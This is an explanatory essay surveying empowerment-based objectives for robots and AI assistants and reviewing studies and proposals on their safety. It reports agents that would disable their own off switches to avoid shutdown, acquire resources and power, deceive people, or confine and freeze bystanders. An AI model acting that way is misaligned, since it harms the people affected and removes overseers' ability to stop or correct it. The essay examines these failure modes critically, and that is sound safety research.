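With the original weights and a gun, the agent stayed in its own half of the arena and shot the player only if they entered it. When the researchers reduced the weight on the agent's own freedom to 0.1 and doubled the negative weight on the player's freedom to −1, it chased the player at greater risk to itself.

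The 2016 and 2018 studies differ in more than whether the agent tries to increase or reduce the player's options, so they are not a controlled comparison. Their evidence is also informal. It comes from two qualitative, observational studies in a custom-made game, according to a thesis summary from the QMUL Game AI Research Group (2020). But the companion and the adversary use the same rule to choose actions and the same measure of the player's options, so the calculation used to free the player can also be used to confine them.

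### How large the weight has to be

A positive sign isn't enough if the weight is too small. We can see this by returning to the five-cell corridor, with the person in cell 1 and a robot that looks two steps ahead and senses only its own position. Let the robot's score be its own empowerment plus w times the person's:

| Weight w | Robot in cell 3, person present | Robot in cell 4, person present | Robot in cell 3, person gone |
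| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 2.16 | 2.32 |
| 0.3 | 2.30 | 2.48 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.58 | 2.32 |

As we saw earlier, any positive weight sends the robot to cell 4, where the person has 1.58 bits. But at a weight of 0.1, the robot still does best by removing the person.

While the person is there, the robot's highest possible score is 2 + 1.58w, which it gets by standing in cell 4. If it removes the person, it scores 2.32. Removing the person therefore raises its score only if w is below 0.32 divided by 1.58, or about 0.20. The game companion gave the player's empowerment two and a half times the weight of its own, so leaving out the transfer term, its w would be 2.5, well above the threshold.

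### When the agent has more to gain

The threshold of 0.20 applies only to this corridor. In general, the agent benefits from removing someone if its gain in bits is more than w times the bits the person loses. The person can't lose more empowerment than they have, but the agent's possible gain has no such limit.

The logarithm in the formula gives the person some protection. If the person can reach N states, the agent gains by removing them only if this multiplies the number of states it can reach by more than N to the power w. In the corridor, the person can reach three cells. With w set to the companion's ratio of 2.5, the robot would need to reach almost 16 times as many cells, but removing the person lets it reach only five instead of four.

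However, options can multiply quickly. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) notes that an agent with five actions has 5ⁿ action sequences of length n. On open floor, most of these sequences lead to the same places, so 3,125 sequences of five moves reach only 61 cells. Tools and machines can give an agent far more distinct outcomes. Each switch it can set independently doubles the number of states it can reach and adds one bit.

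Suppose a person with 10 bits of empowerment is blocking the only way into a control room with 40 switches, and won't move. If the robot looks far enough ahead to set every switch, it gains 40 bits by removing the person. With a weight of 2.5 on the person's empowerment, their loss counts for only 25 bits, so the robot removes them. The weight would have to be above 4 to protect the person, or above 40 if there were 400 switches.

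A weight on the person's freedom that works in testing can fail later if the agent gets better tools, plans further ahead or gains access to more of the world. The designer could set a very high weight from the start, but then the agent's own freedom would barely affect its ordinary decisions.

Another possibility is to stop counting the robot's own empowerment above some limit, such as 10 bits. The robot could then gain at most 10 bits by removing someone, so any weight above 1 on a person's empowerment would protect someone who has 10 bits. But a weighted sum still gives less protection to people with less freedom, so someone with only 1 bit, perhaps because they are ill or already confined, would need a weight above 10.

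### Salge and Polani's replacement for Asimov's laws

A designer could instead rank the objectives, so that no gain to the robot can make up for a loss to a person. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov ranked his Three Laws of Robotics this way. First, a robot must not injure a person or let one come to harm. Second, it must obey people unless that breaks the first law. Third, it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two.

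Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, wanted to capture the intentions behind these laws without relying on words such as "harm", which robots can't easily interpret and people disagree about. They matched each law to a form of empowerment:

| Asimov's law | Matching quantity | Behaviour it encourages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not harm people or let them come to harm | The person's empowerment | Keeping out of the person's way and removing threats |
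| Obey people | How far the person's actions can affect what the robot senses | Staying within the person's influence and responding predictably |
| Protect yourself | The robot's own empowerment | Avoiding damage and loss of movement |

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but can't hurt the robot. The robot can maximise the person's empowerment by standing in the beam to let the person past. It has a reason to do this only when the person is close to the laser, because from farther away the beam doesn't limit where the person could go within the horizon.

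A robot that maximised a person's empowerment would also have a reason not to keep them confined for their own safety. Salge told Quanta Magazine that, as he remembered it, the robots in one of Asimov's books end up putting people in "some kind of safe containers". A person in a container is safe, which satisfies the law against harm, but has almost no empowerment.

The match with obedience is looser. A person can direct a robot that reliably reacts in the same way to the same movement, and people could learn to use such movements as commands. Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is far from following spoken orders.

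Salge and Polani also reversed the direction of the transfer term. The 2016 companion scored higher when it could influence what the player sensed, so being able to lock the player's door would have raised its score. They instead measure the person's influence on the robot. They argue that control over anything the two share is limited, as it was with the shared light, so measuring influence in this direction avoids giving the robot an incentive to take control from the person.

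The robot's own empowerment term can still conflict with the transfer term. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes within a set distance. Its own empowerment is zero inside that distance and low just outside it, so this term moves the robot away from people. The transfer term is highest just outside the shutdown distance, because there the person can stop the robot by taking a step. Whether the robot stays where someone can stop it depends on the weights given to the terms.

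### Ranking or weighing

Salge and Polani see problems with both ways of combining the terms. If the person's empowerment always comes first, the robot will nearly always find a small way to increase it and will never get to the other terms. A weighted sum avoids this, but they ask whether there is any non-arbitrary way to choose the weights.

Asimov's ranking has a similar problem. Suppose a robot must either give one person a slight scratch or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. Under a strict reading of the laws, it must let the robots be destroyed. Salge and Polani think some injuries must be too small to justify losing every robot, since people would have none left to help or protect them.

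They suggest that a longer horizon could resolve the conflict. A robot that looked far enough ahead would protect itself and respond to people because both would increase people's empowerment later. If they are right, a designer could leave out the term for the robot's own empowerment. They present this as a conjecture, and none of their simulations tests it.

A longer horizon would be hard to achieve. Salge and Polani say their method is best suited to immediate obstruction and interference. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet, but it would register only the restrictions an environmental law places on people now, not the later damage the law prevents. The robot would also need to recognise people and know what they can do and sense. Salge and Polani don't offer the three terms as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

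Their paper says little about the risk that a powerful AI would take control. They call the "kill switch" a crude safety measure, because shutting a robot down in the middle of a vital task could hurt someone. They also suggest that an autonomous robot that learns about others as it goes along would need to be socialised, much as a young animal is.

Quanta Magazine's writer, not Salge, raised Bostrom's fear of powerful systems that pursue only their own interests. Salge answered that the robot should also look after a person's empowerment. He said he was "a bit on the fence" about runaway AI and was more concerned in the short term about jobs, privacy and a possible loss of democracy.

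### A robot that moves among people

*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) applied Salge and Polani's idea to a robot crossing a space with five simulated people in it. The robot was rewarded for reaching its destination without collisions, with a weight of 0.25, and for the people's empowerment, with a weight of 0.75. It was not rewarded for keeping its own options open.

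They compared it with a robot that a similar method had trained without the empowerment term:

| Robot | Robot's travel time | People's travel time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without human empowerment | 10.6 s | 10.7 s |
| Trained with human empowerment | 10.9 s | 9.1 s |
| Invisible to the people | 11.5 s | 9.1 s |

The robot without the empowerment term had learned that people would get out of its way. The robot with the term took 0.3 seconds longer, while people reached their destinations as quickly as when they couldn't see a robot. Van der Heiden and colleagues also asked 30 volunteers to steer a simulated person past the robots, and the volunteers rated the one with the empowerment term as more social.

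This is better evidence than the dungeon game because it includes measurements and real people's judgements. But the conflict was mild, since the robot earned at most 1 point for reaching its destination and its own interest therefore couldn't outweigh everyone else's. Van der Heiden and colleagues say that a self-empowering robot would try to push people away, but they didn't include one in their comparison.

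### Social empowerment

Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, used empowerment to improve teamwork between artificial agents. Agents that train together can come to rely on their partners' habits and stop paying attention to what the partners actually do. To counter this, the researchers added one of two bonuses to the team's shared reward. The transfer bonus measures how much one agent's action could change what another does next. The joint bonus measures how much the whole team's actions could affect the next state of the world.

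In one task, a "speaker" guided a "listener" to a target past obstacles that only the speaker could see. The transfer bonus raised the listener's success rate from 40.5 to 61.1 per cent, though it made almost no difference in an easier version without obstacles. In another task, three agents had to reach three different landmarks. The joint bonus raised their success rate from 80.5 to 95.9 per cent and reduced collisions from 53.3 to 13.3 per cent. The joint bonus also more than halved collisions between simulated cars at road junctions.

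These agents had no conflict of interest, because they all received the same task reward. The joint bonus would be a poor safeguard for a person working with a powerful robot. If the robot and the person can each reach three states independently, they have nine combinations, or 3.17 bits. If the robot can reach 16 states and locks the person into one state, they have 16 combinations, or 4 bits. The joint bonus is therefore higher when the person has no freedom left.

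Van der Heiden and colleagues didn't test their agents with people or with any partner the agents hadn't trained with. For competitive settings, they suggest training agents to minimise their opponents' empowerment, which is what Guckelsberger and colleagues' adversary did to the player.

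## Would an agent built to increase human freedom be safe?

The companion in the dungeon game valued its own freedom of action as well as the player's. A human-empowering agent values only the freedom of action of the person it serves, so it has no interest of its own to weigh against theirs. It could still do harm by miscounting the person's options, by stopping them from giving options up, or by making itself so powerful or necessary that they can't do without it.

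### Cannell's argument

The best case for such an agent starts from instrumental convergence, which is also the premise of the case for fearing AI. Jacob Cannell (2022) argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that if health, wealth, knowledge and influence are useful for almost any goal, an AI can help people by getting them these things, without knowing their goals. The AI also wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, which could be wrong from the start and would go out of date as people changed.

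Cannell compares two AI systems with nearly the same design. Each learns to predict the world, including itself and the people in it. Each then imagines possible futures, finds a particular agent in them, estimates that agent's empowerment, and acts to raise it. The agent is the AI itself in the selfish system and people in the altruistic one. Cannell calls the selfish system a pure case of the dangerous AI that "does not love or hate us". He points out that nearly every technical objection to the altruistic system also applies to the selfish one. Anyone who thinks an AI could pursue its own empowerment well enough to threaten us should therefore accept that an AI could pursue ours just as well.

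This is a better argument that such a system could work than that it would be safe. Designers can tell an agent which motors and sensors are its own, but the agent has to work out which things in the world are people and which of their movements are choices. A human-empowering agent may also leave a person stuck if it overestimates that person's options, whereas a self-empowering agent that overestimates its own options makes bad plans and becomes less of a threat.

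One commenter on Cannell's essay doubted that an AI would learn a concept of empowerment that held up in unfamiliar cases. The commenter said they had a concept of empowerment themselves but wouldn't know how to spend a trillion dollars empowering a pet turtle. Cannell replied that designers would build the measure of empowerment in as the AI's objective, so the AI wouldn't have to learn it from examples. The designers would need a formula that works for people, and several groups have tried to find one.

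### Helping without knowing the goal

Two years before Cannell's essay, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had tested the idea with real users. The name is short for "assistance via empowerment". Their agent's reward has two parts:

R = R_original + c × E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the agent's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c sets how much that estimate counts. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors. If one is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, the robot opens only two doors, because opening the others would give the person nowhere new to go.

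Most earlier assistants tried to infer the person's goal from their behaviour. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a gridworld where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, either in a corner or in the centre. The agent could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. They ran 100 trials of each kind:

| What the helper did | Success, corner | Average steps | Success, centre | Average steps |
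| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose between two possible goals, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Chose between two possible goals, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treated every cell as a possible goal | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximised the person's empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |

The averages leave out failed trials. The helper that inferred the person's goal was faster when its list of candidate goals was short and correct. Otherwise, it sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, and both stayed stuck. The empowerment helper avoided this problem because it didn't try to infer the goal.

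In the user study, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. A "copilot" program that couldn't see the site could override their controls. It was rewarded for landing there, and one version also got an empowerment bonus. Empowerment itself takes too long to compute during play, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely the end points varied. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent. Players agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier, but the difference in how much control they felt they had could have been due to chance.

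The copilot slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer. But most of its reward came from the task, so the study doesn't show how a purely human-empowering agent would behave. When Du and colleagues made c too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which prevented any landing.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching another agent, without a simulator or a list of that agent's possible actions. They called the agent being helped the leader and tried three measures of how much choice it has. The first is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps, the second is the entropy of those states, and the third is the entropy of the leader's next action alone.

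In one gridworld, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. A helper with a long enough horizon learned to stand on it. In another, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the leader needed no help. A far-sighted helper kept out of the way, but one with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside the corridor.

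Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested harder games. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, a helper trained to increase the leader's choice did about as well as one trained to increase the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained to increase the leader's choice protected it better than helpers trained to increase its reward. The researchers think this is because the measure of choice gave the helpers information at every step, whereas the leader's reward changed only when something went wrong.

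Both games used the third measure, which depends on what the leader is likely to do next. Like effective empowerment, it is zero for a leader that could go anywhere but always goes north. A helper that maximised this measure could raise it by making a decisive person hesitate.

### Learning which actions matter

In 2024, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offered a way to estimate effective empowerment, which depends on the actions a person really takes, without random simulated flights or a count of states. The method uses contrastive learning. A program is given real pairs of an earlier and a later situation, mixed with false pairs, and learns to tell which are real. It does this once with the person's action as an input and once without. If including the action makes the later situation much easier to recognise, the action had a large effect. The assistant's reward is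 the difference between the two scores.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports tests in Du and colleagues' gridworld with two, five, seven and ten blocks. With two blocks, the older method did equally well and learned faster. With more, it did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new method still helped. The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The figures are the average scores of a simulated cook, trained by imitation, with each kind of assistant:

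| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Inferring the cook's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the Cramped Room, two of the three trained assistants did worse than one acting at random, so a poor estimate of what helps can be worse than no estimate. The contrastive method did best in all three kitchens, but no real people took part.

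The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and reward. If E is the person's effective empowerment, J is their average reward over many possible goals, and β measures how reliably they choose good actions, then for a long enough horizon:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

Raising E therefore raises the lower bound on a person's average reward. The proof assumes that possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state can eventually be reached. People's goals aren't spread evenly. Even if they were, an assistant could raise the average over possible goals while making one person's actual goal harder to achieve.

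### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Several members of the same team then moved from games to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants that suggest the next piece of code while someone writes a program. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part where the assistant misjudged what they intended. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a real choice to make.

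They took programs that a language model had written for 4,138 contest problems and cut each one at a random point. Another model then estimated how likely each continuation was. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation that met this condition:

−log₂ (probability of the continuation) < η

A small η makes the assistant stop early. At η = 0.32 it learns from continuations that are at least 80 per cent likely, and at η = 4 from those that are at least 6 per cent likely. The reasoning is that a programmer who types predictable text has little influence over the program, so the programmer loses little if the assistant types it instead.

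In simulations, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 new problems. On average, the trained assistants nearly tripled its success rate compared with assistants that had learned from the same programs without the stopping rule. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to solve a problem with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which:

| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained, limited to 20 tokens |
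| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 78 per cent said they would rather use the assistant trained to empower people, and 61 per cent found its suggestions more relevant. With so few participants, the second result could easily be chance.

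This was the first use of the objective to train language-model agents, according to Ellis and colleagues, and participants in the user study liked the result. But the assistant learns only to leave unpredictable text alone, and never estimates what the programmer will be able to do later. The rival assistant in the study had no training in when to stop, so participants may have preferred this one because its interruptions were shorter and less frequent. An assistant that suggests a line of code also has few ways to restrict anybody.

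### Counting goals instead of outcomes

The assistants described so far treat freedom as influence over outcomes, whether or not anyone could want those outcomes or choose among them sensibly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose counting the goals a person could achieve. A goal can be any set of states that someone might want the world to be in. The agent doesn't guess which goal the person has. It goes through the possible goals one at a time, predicts what the person would do if they had that goal, and estimates their chance of success. The person's power is:

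W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the chance of achieving goal g, and the sum runs over all possible goals. If a person can bring about any one of k goals with certainty, W is log₂ k, the same as their empowerment. The exponent ζ, which Heitzig and Potham set to 2, makes reliable outcomes count for more. Suppose a person has two buttons. Each button has its own two possible outcomes, and a coin toss decides between them, so there are four outcomes in all. The person's empowerment is 1 bit, because an observer who sees the outcome can tell which button they pressed. Their power by the new formula is log₂(4 × ¼), or zero, because they can't count on getting any of the four.

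The formula also takes account of human error. Suppose a person chooses from a menu of k items, and any one item they want is e³ (about 20) times as likely to be picked as any one of the others. As the menu grows, so does the chance of a mistake:

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the item they want | Empowerment | Power by the new formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 83% | 2.32 bits | 1.80 bits |
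| 19 | 53% | 4.25 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 bits | 1.51 bits |

An agent that maximised empowerment would make the menu as long as it could. Heitzig and Potham's agent would stop at about 19 items.

In the 2025 version, the agent assumes that people prepare for the worst thing it hasn't publicly ruled out. It can therefore raise their power by making binding promises, such as labelling its buttons and always doing what the labels say. Heitzig and Potham admit that this assumption isn't meant to be realistic, but they chose it because it gives the agent a reason to be predictable. The agent also has a reason to follow social norms, since people make plans expecting others to follow those norms.

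To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive this formula from a list of conditions:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

The sum has one term for each person, and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours those with little power. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, the value chosen in 2025, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the agent takes away one person's last choice, that person's term rises to 1. The total is then above 1, so P falls however much the other person gains. In the weighted sum used for the game companion, a large enough gain to one party could always outweigh another's loss.

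However, the protection weakens as the population grows. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them drops to zero and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1.25, so P improves. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others, each starting with 1 bit, cannot outweigh the loss of a person's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, and the agent would then attend almost only to the people with the least power.

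### Why the agent doesn't maximise fully

The agent then favours actions that lead to high values of P over time, but it doesn't always take the best one. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term human power expected after the action, in bits, and β is a setting. If β is 5, an action with a Q one bit higher than another's is 32 times as likely to be chosen.

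Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They expect their formula to miss some aspects of power, and an agent that pushed the measured aspects as high as possible might drive the unmeasured ones down to terrible levels. Some randomness also lets the agent experiment and improve its model of the world.

Soft maximisation makes little difference when the formula is badly wrong. If an error makes a harmful action look 10 bits better than a harmless one, an agent with β at 5 is 2⁵⁰ times as likely to choose the harmful action, which makes that choice practically certain. A lower β would help but also make the agent more erratic when the formula was right.

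The 2025 proposal included one learning experiment, in which a person in a small gridworld was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. The 2026 paper adds proofs about simple situations and leaves large-scale testing to later work.

### When people want fewer options

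People use some of their freedom to make choices that reduce it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges that a family with a new child has fewer places to go on holiday, and that an assistant shouldn't stop people from having children. Commenters on Cannell's essay mentioned tourists who board a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. One of them cited the copilot in Lunar Lander, since landing reduces the number of places the craft can go.

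Cannell replied that the copilot hovered because it looked only a few moments ahead, and that landing would keep more options open if the fuel could run out and the pilot had years of life ahead. His title says "almost" because he accepted that the agent would favour long-term options over short-term pleasures such as an expensive meal. He suggested using a learned model of human values for the short term.

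The commenter answered that no horizon is right. If it is too short, the agent hovers over people, and if it is too long, the agent never lets them spend their savings. Another commenter asked what the agent would do if she decided to end her life after 500 years. Cannell said that an agent devoted only to her empowerment would never want her to give up, and argued that any well-designed AI would try to prevent suicide. That reply defends the agent for overriding her choice, so it can't also show that the agent leaves such choices to her.

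Charlie Steiner, another commenter, feared that the agent would want to change what people value. People have less power left after they use it, so the agent would prefer that they wanted power for its own sake. Cannell replied that a very capable AI would do better to create wealth for people than to make them want it more. But the agent could do both, so his reply doesn't remove Steiner's concern.

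The agent might also block any choice a person can't take back. Heitzig and Potham's partial answer is that an irreversible choice is itself an option. If the agent blocks it, the person can achieve one less goal, which immediately reduces their power. So the agent has a reason to check that the person means it and then to obey.

Heitzig and Potham work through a case where a person can order the agent to do A or B but presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. The discount factor is 0.99, so each step of delay reduces the value of getting what they want by about 1 per cent. The agent asks for confirmation once, which gives the person a discounted chance of 0.964 of getting what they want, compared with 0.891 if it obeys the first order and 0.958 if it asks twice.

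That calculation assumes an agent that cares only about the person's power now. An agent that also cares about the person's later power has a reason to delay obeying, because the person keeps the choice until someone acts on it. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham find that more patient agents ask more often, though they expect any such agent to obey eventually. The agent would ideally have the person always able to make the irreversible choice but never making it. It could bring this about by persuasion, without blocking anything.

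### Options that exist only on paper

Empowerment counts outcomes among your options even when you have no way of finding out how to reach them. For example, some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but you have no way of finding it. Cannell raises this problem himself and concludes that a good measure should count only what a person could realistically work out how to do.

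In a commenter's more sinister version, an agent could sit a person in front of a box that scrambles whatever they type and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Suppose there are 1,024 keys, each leading to a different future, and the person can't tell which key does what. Their empowerment is still 10 bits. But they have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of achieving each goal. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 formula squares these chances and adds them up, which gives 1,024 × (1/1,024)² = 1/1,024. The person's power is the base-2 logarithm of that sum, −10 bits, and the agent could raise it by labelling the keys.

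This remedy depends on the agent's model of what people know. An agent that wrongly believed the person could read the code would credit them with the full 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour, leading to a kind of "wishful thinking". They call for independent testers to look for such faults.

An agent with an accurate model could still deceive people. If everyone would achieve more by trusting one another than by knowing how others really behave, the agent has a reason to keep them misinformed. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the agent for gaps between people's beliefs about each other and its own beliefs about them. But the designer would again have to choose how heavily to weight the penalty, and a large enough gain in measured power would outweigh it.

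### Power as a means of helping

A human-empowering agent can help more if it has more money, computing power and influence, so it has a reason to acquire them. Cannell accepts this, and expects altruistic and selfish agents to behave alike at first. He calls this similarity "probably bad news for alignment", because people couldn't tell from what an agent said or did which kind they had built. He proposes testing agents in sealed simulations, where their plans might diverge sooner, and examining their internal workings.

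A self-empowering agent keeps the power it gains, but Cannell thinks a human-empowering agent might eventually hand over all its computing resources to people, once people can run as software. It would do so only when it calculated that people would gain more from the resources than from its help. Heitzig and Potham note that an agent doing scientific research might make discoveries that only it could understand, and so unintentionally become more powerful than the people it was helping.

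An agent built to increase human freedom may still prevent people from switching it off. Heitzig and Potham analyse such an agent that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button gives the person an extra option, but a person who destroys a useful agent loses its help for good. The agent disables the destroy button under most settings. It leaves the pause button working unless it thinks the person is too likely to press either button, or unless its help is too valuable. People are therefore less likely to be able to stop an agent that believes it is very useful.

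Under the definition used for guards and locked doors, such an agent dominates the person even if it has given them more options than they ever had before, because it decides whether the buttons work and the person can't change that. Cannell argues that people need to be able to correct an AI only if it has the wrong objective. But people most need to switch off an agent when it overestimates how much it is helping, which is also when it is most likely to have disabled the switch.

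### Depending on the agent for everything

Suppose a person without keys is in a building with 1,024 rooms, and an agent opens any door they walk up to. They can reach every room, so they have 10 bits of empowerment. If the agent breaks down or stops helping, they are stuck where they are with zero bits. The agent could instead give the person keys to 256 rooms and leave the rest locked. The person would then have only 8 bits, but would keep them whatever happened to the agent.

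An agent that expects to go on helping will keep the keys, since 10 bits is more than 8. The measure treats the agent's future behaviour as a fixed, reliable part of the world. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume that at any time there is a small chance it will start to act at random, or even try to minimise people's power.

How large the assumed chance has to be depends on how the agent treats risk. If it simply averaged the bits, it would hand over the keys only if it thought the chance of failure was above 20 per cent. Heitzig and Potham's formula for uncertain futures gives far more weight to the worst outcomes. With all its aversion settings at 1 and a single step to consider, the agent compares:

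(1 − p) × 2⁻¹⁰ + p × 2⁰ with 2⁻⁸

The first expression gives the value of keeping the keys, where p is the chance of failure, and the second gives the value of handing them over. The smaller value is better, so the agent hands over the keys if p is above about 0.3 per cent.

Requiring the agent to plan for its own hostility is stricter than requiring it to plan for a breakdown. Having the keys protects a person if the agent stops working, but a hostile agent might take them back or change the locks. The agent would therefore have to leave people with resources it couldn't later seize, and there might be few of those if the agent were very powerful.

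People can also become dependent by losing skills or the habit of deciding for themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports the first large-scale evidence that conversations with current AI assistants have real potential to disempower their users. It warns that training assistants to satisfy users in the short term may weaken those users' power in the long term, and suggests that assistants check in with people from time to time. Nobody had trained these assistants to maximise a measure of human freedom.

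The coding assistant that stops at decisions might do better, because programmers who use it still make the important choices themselves. Ellis and colleagues gave each participant 15 minutes with each assistant, after 25 minutes of working alone. They didn't test how well people could program without help afterwards, so we can't tell from their study whether the assistant left them more capable or more dependent.

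## Who loses freedom when an assistant helps one person?

Most of the human-empowering agents described so far had one person to help and nobody else to consider. A robot in a home or on a hospital ward would work among several people, and *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies how helping one person affects the others.

Their simulations have three parties: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The assistant is meant to help the user, not the bystander, who shares the environment and may never have agreed to the assistant's presence. The assistant is either a robot that takes up a cell of the grid or a program that moves objects without having a body. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their own goal, and neither reward depends on the other, so any conflict comes from the layout of the grid and the assistant's actions.

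The question arose from caregiving. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner point out in a short conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), that a carer often aims to improve someone's autonomy, not just to help with a particular task. Empowerment suits that aim, but family members and other carers are often present too.

### Worse off compared with what?

To say that an assistant has cost someone freedom, we need to know how much they would have had otherwise. The reference policy supplies the comparison. It is a rule for how some other assistant would behave in the same place. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander can expect less empowerment with it than under the reference policy:

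expected E_B under π_A < expected E_B under π_ref

E_B is the bystander's empowerment, π_A is the assistant's policy, and π_ref is the reference policy, which in the experiments chooses the assistant's actions at random.

A random assistant is a different reference point from no assistant, because it moves things by accident. Suppose boxes have trapped a bystander in a corner, where they have 0 bits of empowerment. If a random assistant would free them a quarter of the time, giving them 2 bits, the reference is 0.5 bits on average. An assistant that never touches those boxes leaves the bystander at 0 bits, so it counts as disempowering them even though they are no worse off than before.

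The comparison can also hide a loss. Suppose a bystander starts with 2 bits, and a random assistant would reduce this to 1.2 bits on average. An assistant that leaves them with 1.5 bits has taken half a bit from them, but they count as better off under the test.

### When helping one person costs another

Yang and colleagues prove that an assistant disempowers a bystander when it systematically chooses actions that increase the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense. A small example shows why the choices have to be systematic. An assistant stands between the user and a hallway, next to a box, and has three possible actions:

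| Assistant's action | User's empowerment | Bystander's empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push the box into the hallway | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Step aside | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Stay put | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A random assistant takes each action a third of the time, so each person can expect 1.33 bits. An assistant that cares only about the user never stays put and has no preference between the other two actions. If it chooses by tossing a coin, the user has 2 bits and the bystander can expect only 1 bit. If it always steps aside, both people do better than with the random assistant.

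For a single decision like this, we can write the bystander's gain or loss as:

change in E_B = Σ [π_A(a) − π_ref(a)] × b(a)

The sum runs over the assistant's actions, and b(a) is the bystander's empowerment after action a. The bracket is positive for actions the assistant takes more often than the reference policy would. With the coin toss, the sum is (½ − ⅓) × 0 + (½ − ⅓) × 2 + (0 − ⅓) × 2, or −0.33 bits.

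The user's empowerment enters through the assistant's choices. Suppose the assistant starts from the reference policy and tilts it slightly towards helping the user, multiplying the probability of each action by e^(λu(a)) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here u(a) is the user's empowerment after action a, and λ is a small positive number. Then:

change in E_B ≈ λ × Cov(u, b)

The covariance, Cov(u, b), is negative when actions that are better for the user tend to be worse for the bystander. In the example it is −0.44, so even a slight tilt towards the user makes the bystander worse off. One harmful action wouldn't be enough to make the covariance negative if the assistant's other ways of helping the user also helped the bystander. When the assistant makes many decisions in a row, its early choices also determine which trade-offs it faces later.

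### One hallway and four kinds of assistant

In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues used grids they had designed by hand. The user started trapped in a corner, and the layout included a hallway wide enough for only one person or robot at a time. The user and the bystander first learned to pursue their goals beside an assistant that acted at random. The researchers then fixed both their policies and trained the assistant without giving it either person's goal. They tried four objectives, each rewarding some measure of the user's empowerment or choice.

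One assistant could push and pull any box next to it. It pushed a box that shut the bystander in the hallway, and never pulled it back. Moving aside and leaving the box alone would have helped the user just as much, so this is harm by indifference, in the terms used for the five-cell corridor.

A second assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, helped the user less than the first but reduced the bystander's freedom about as much. Limiting what an assistant can do may therefore make it less useful without making it safer, especially if the limit stops it from undoing its mistakes.

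A third assistant had no body and could move any box on the grid by one cell. It couldn't block anyone itself, but it still disempowered the bystander. A fourth could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more and more as training went on, although its reward depended only on the user. The more it froze the bystander, the more empowerment the user had. The bystander lost empowerment with all four assistants, whichever of the four objectives the researchers used.

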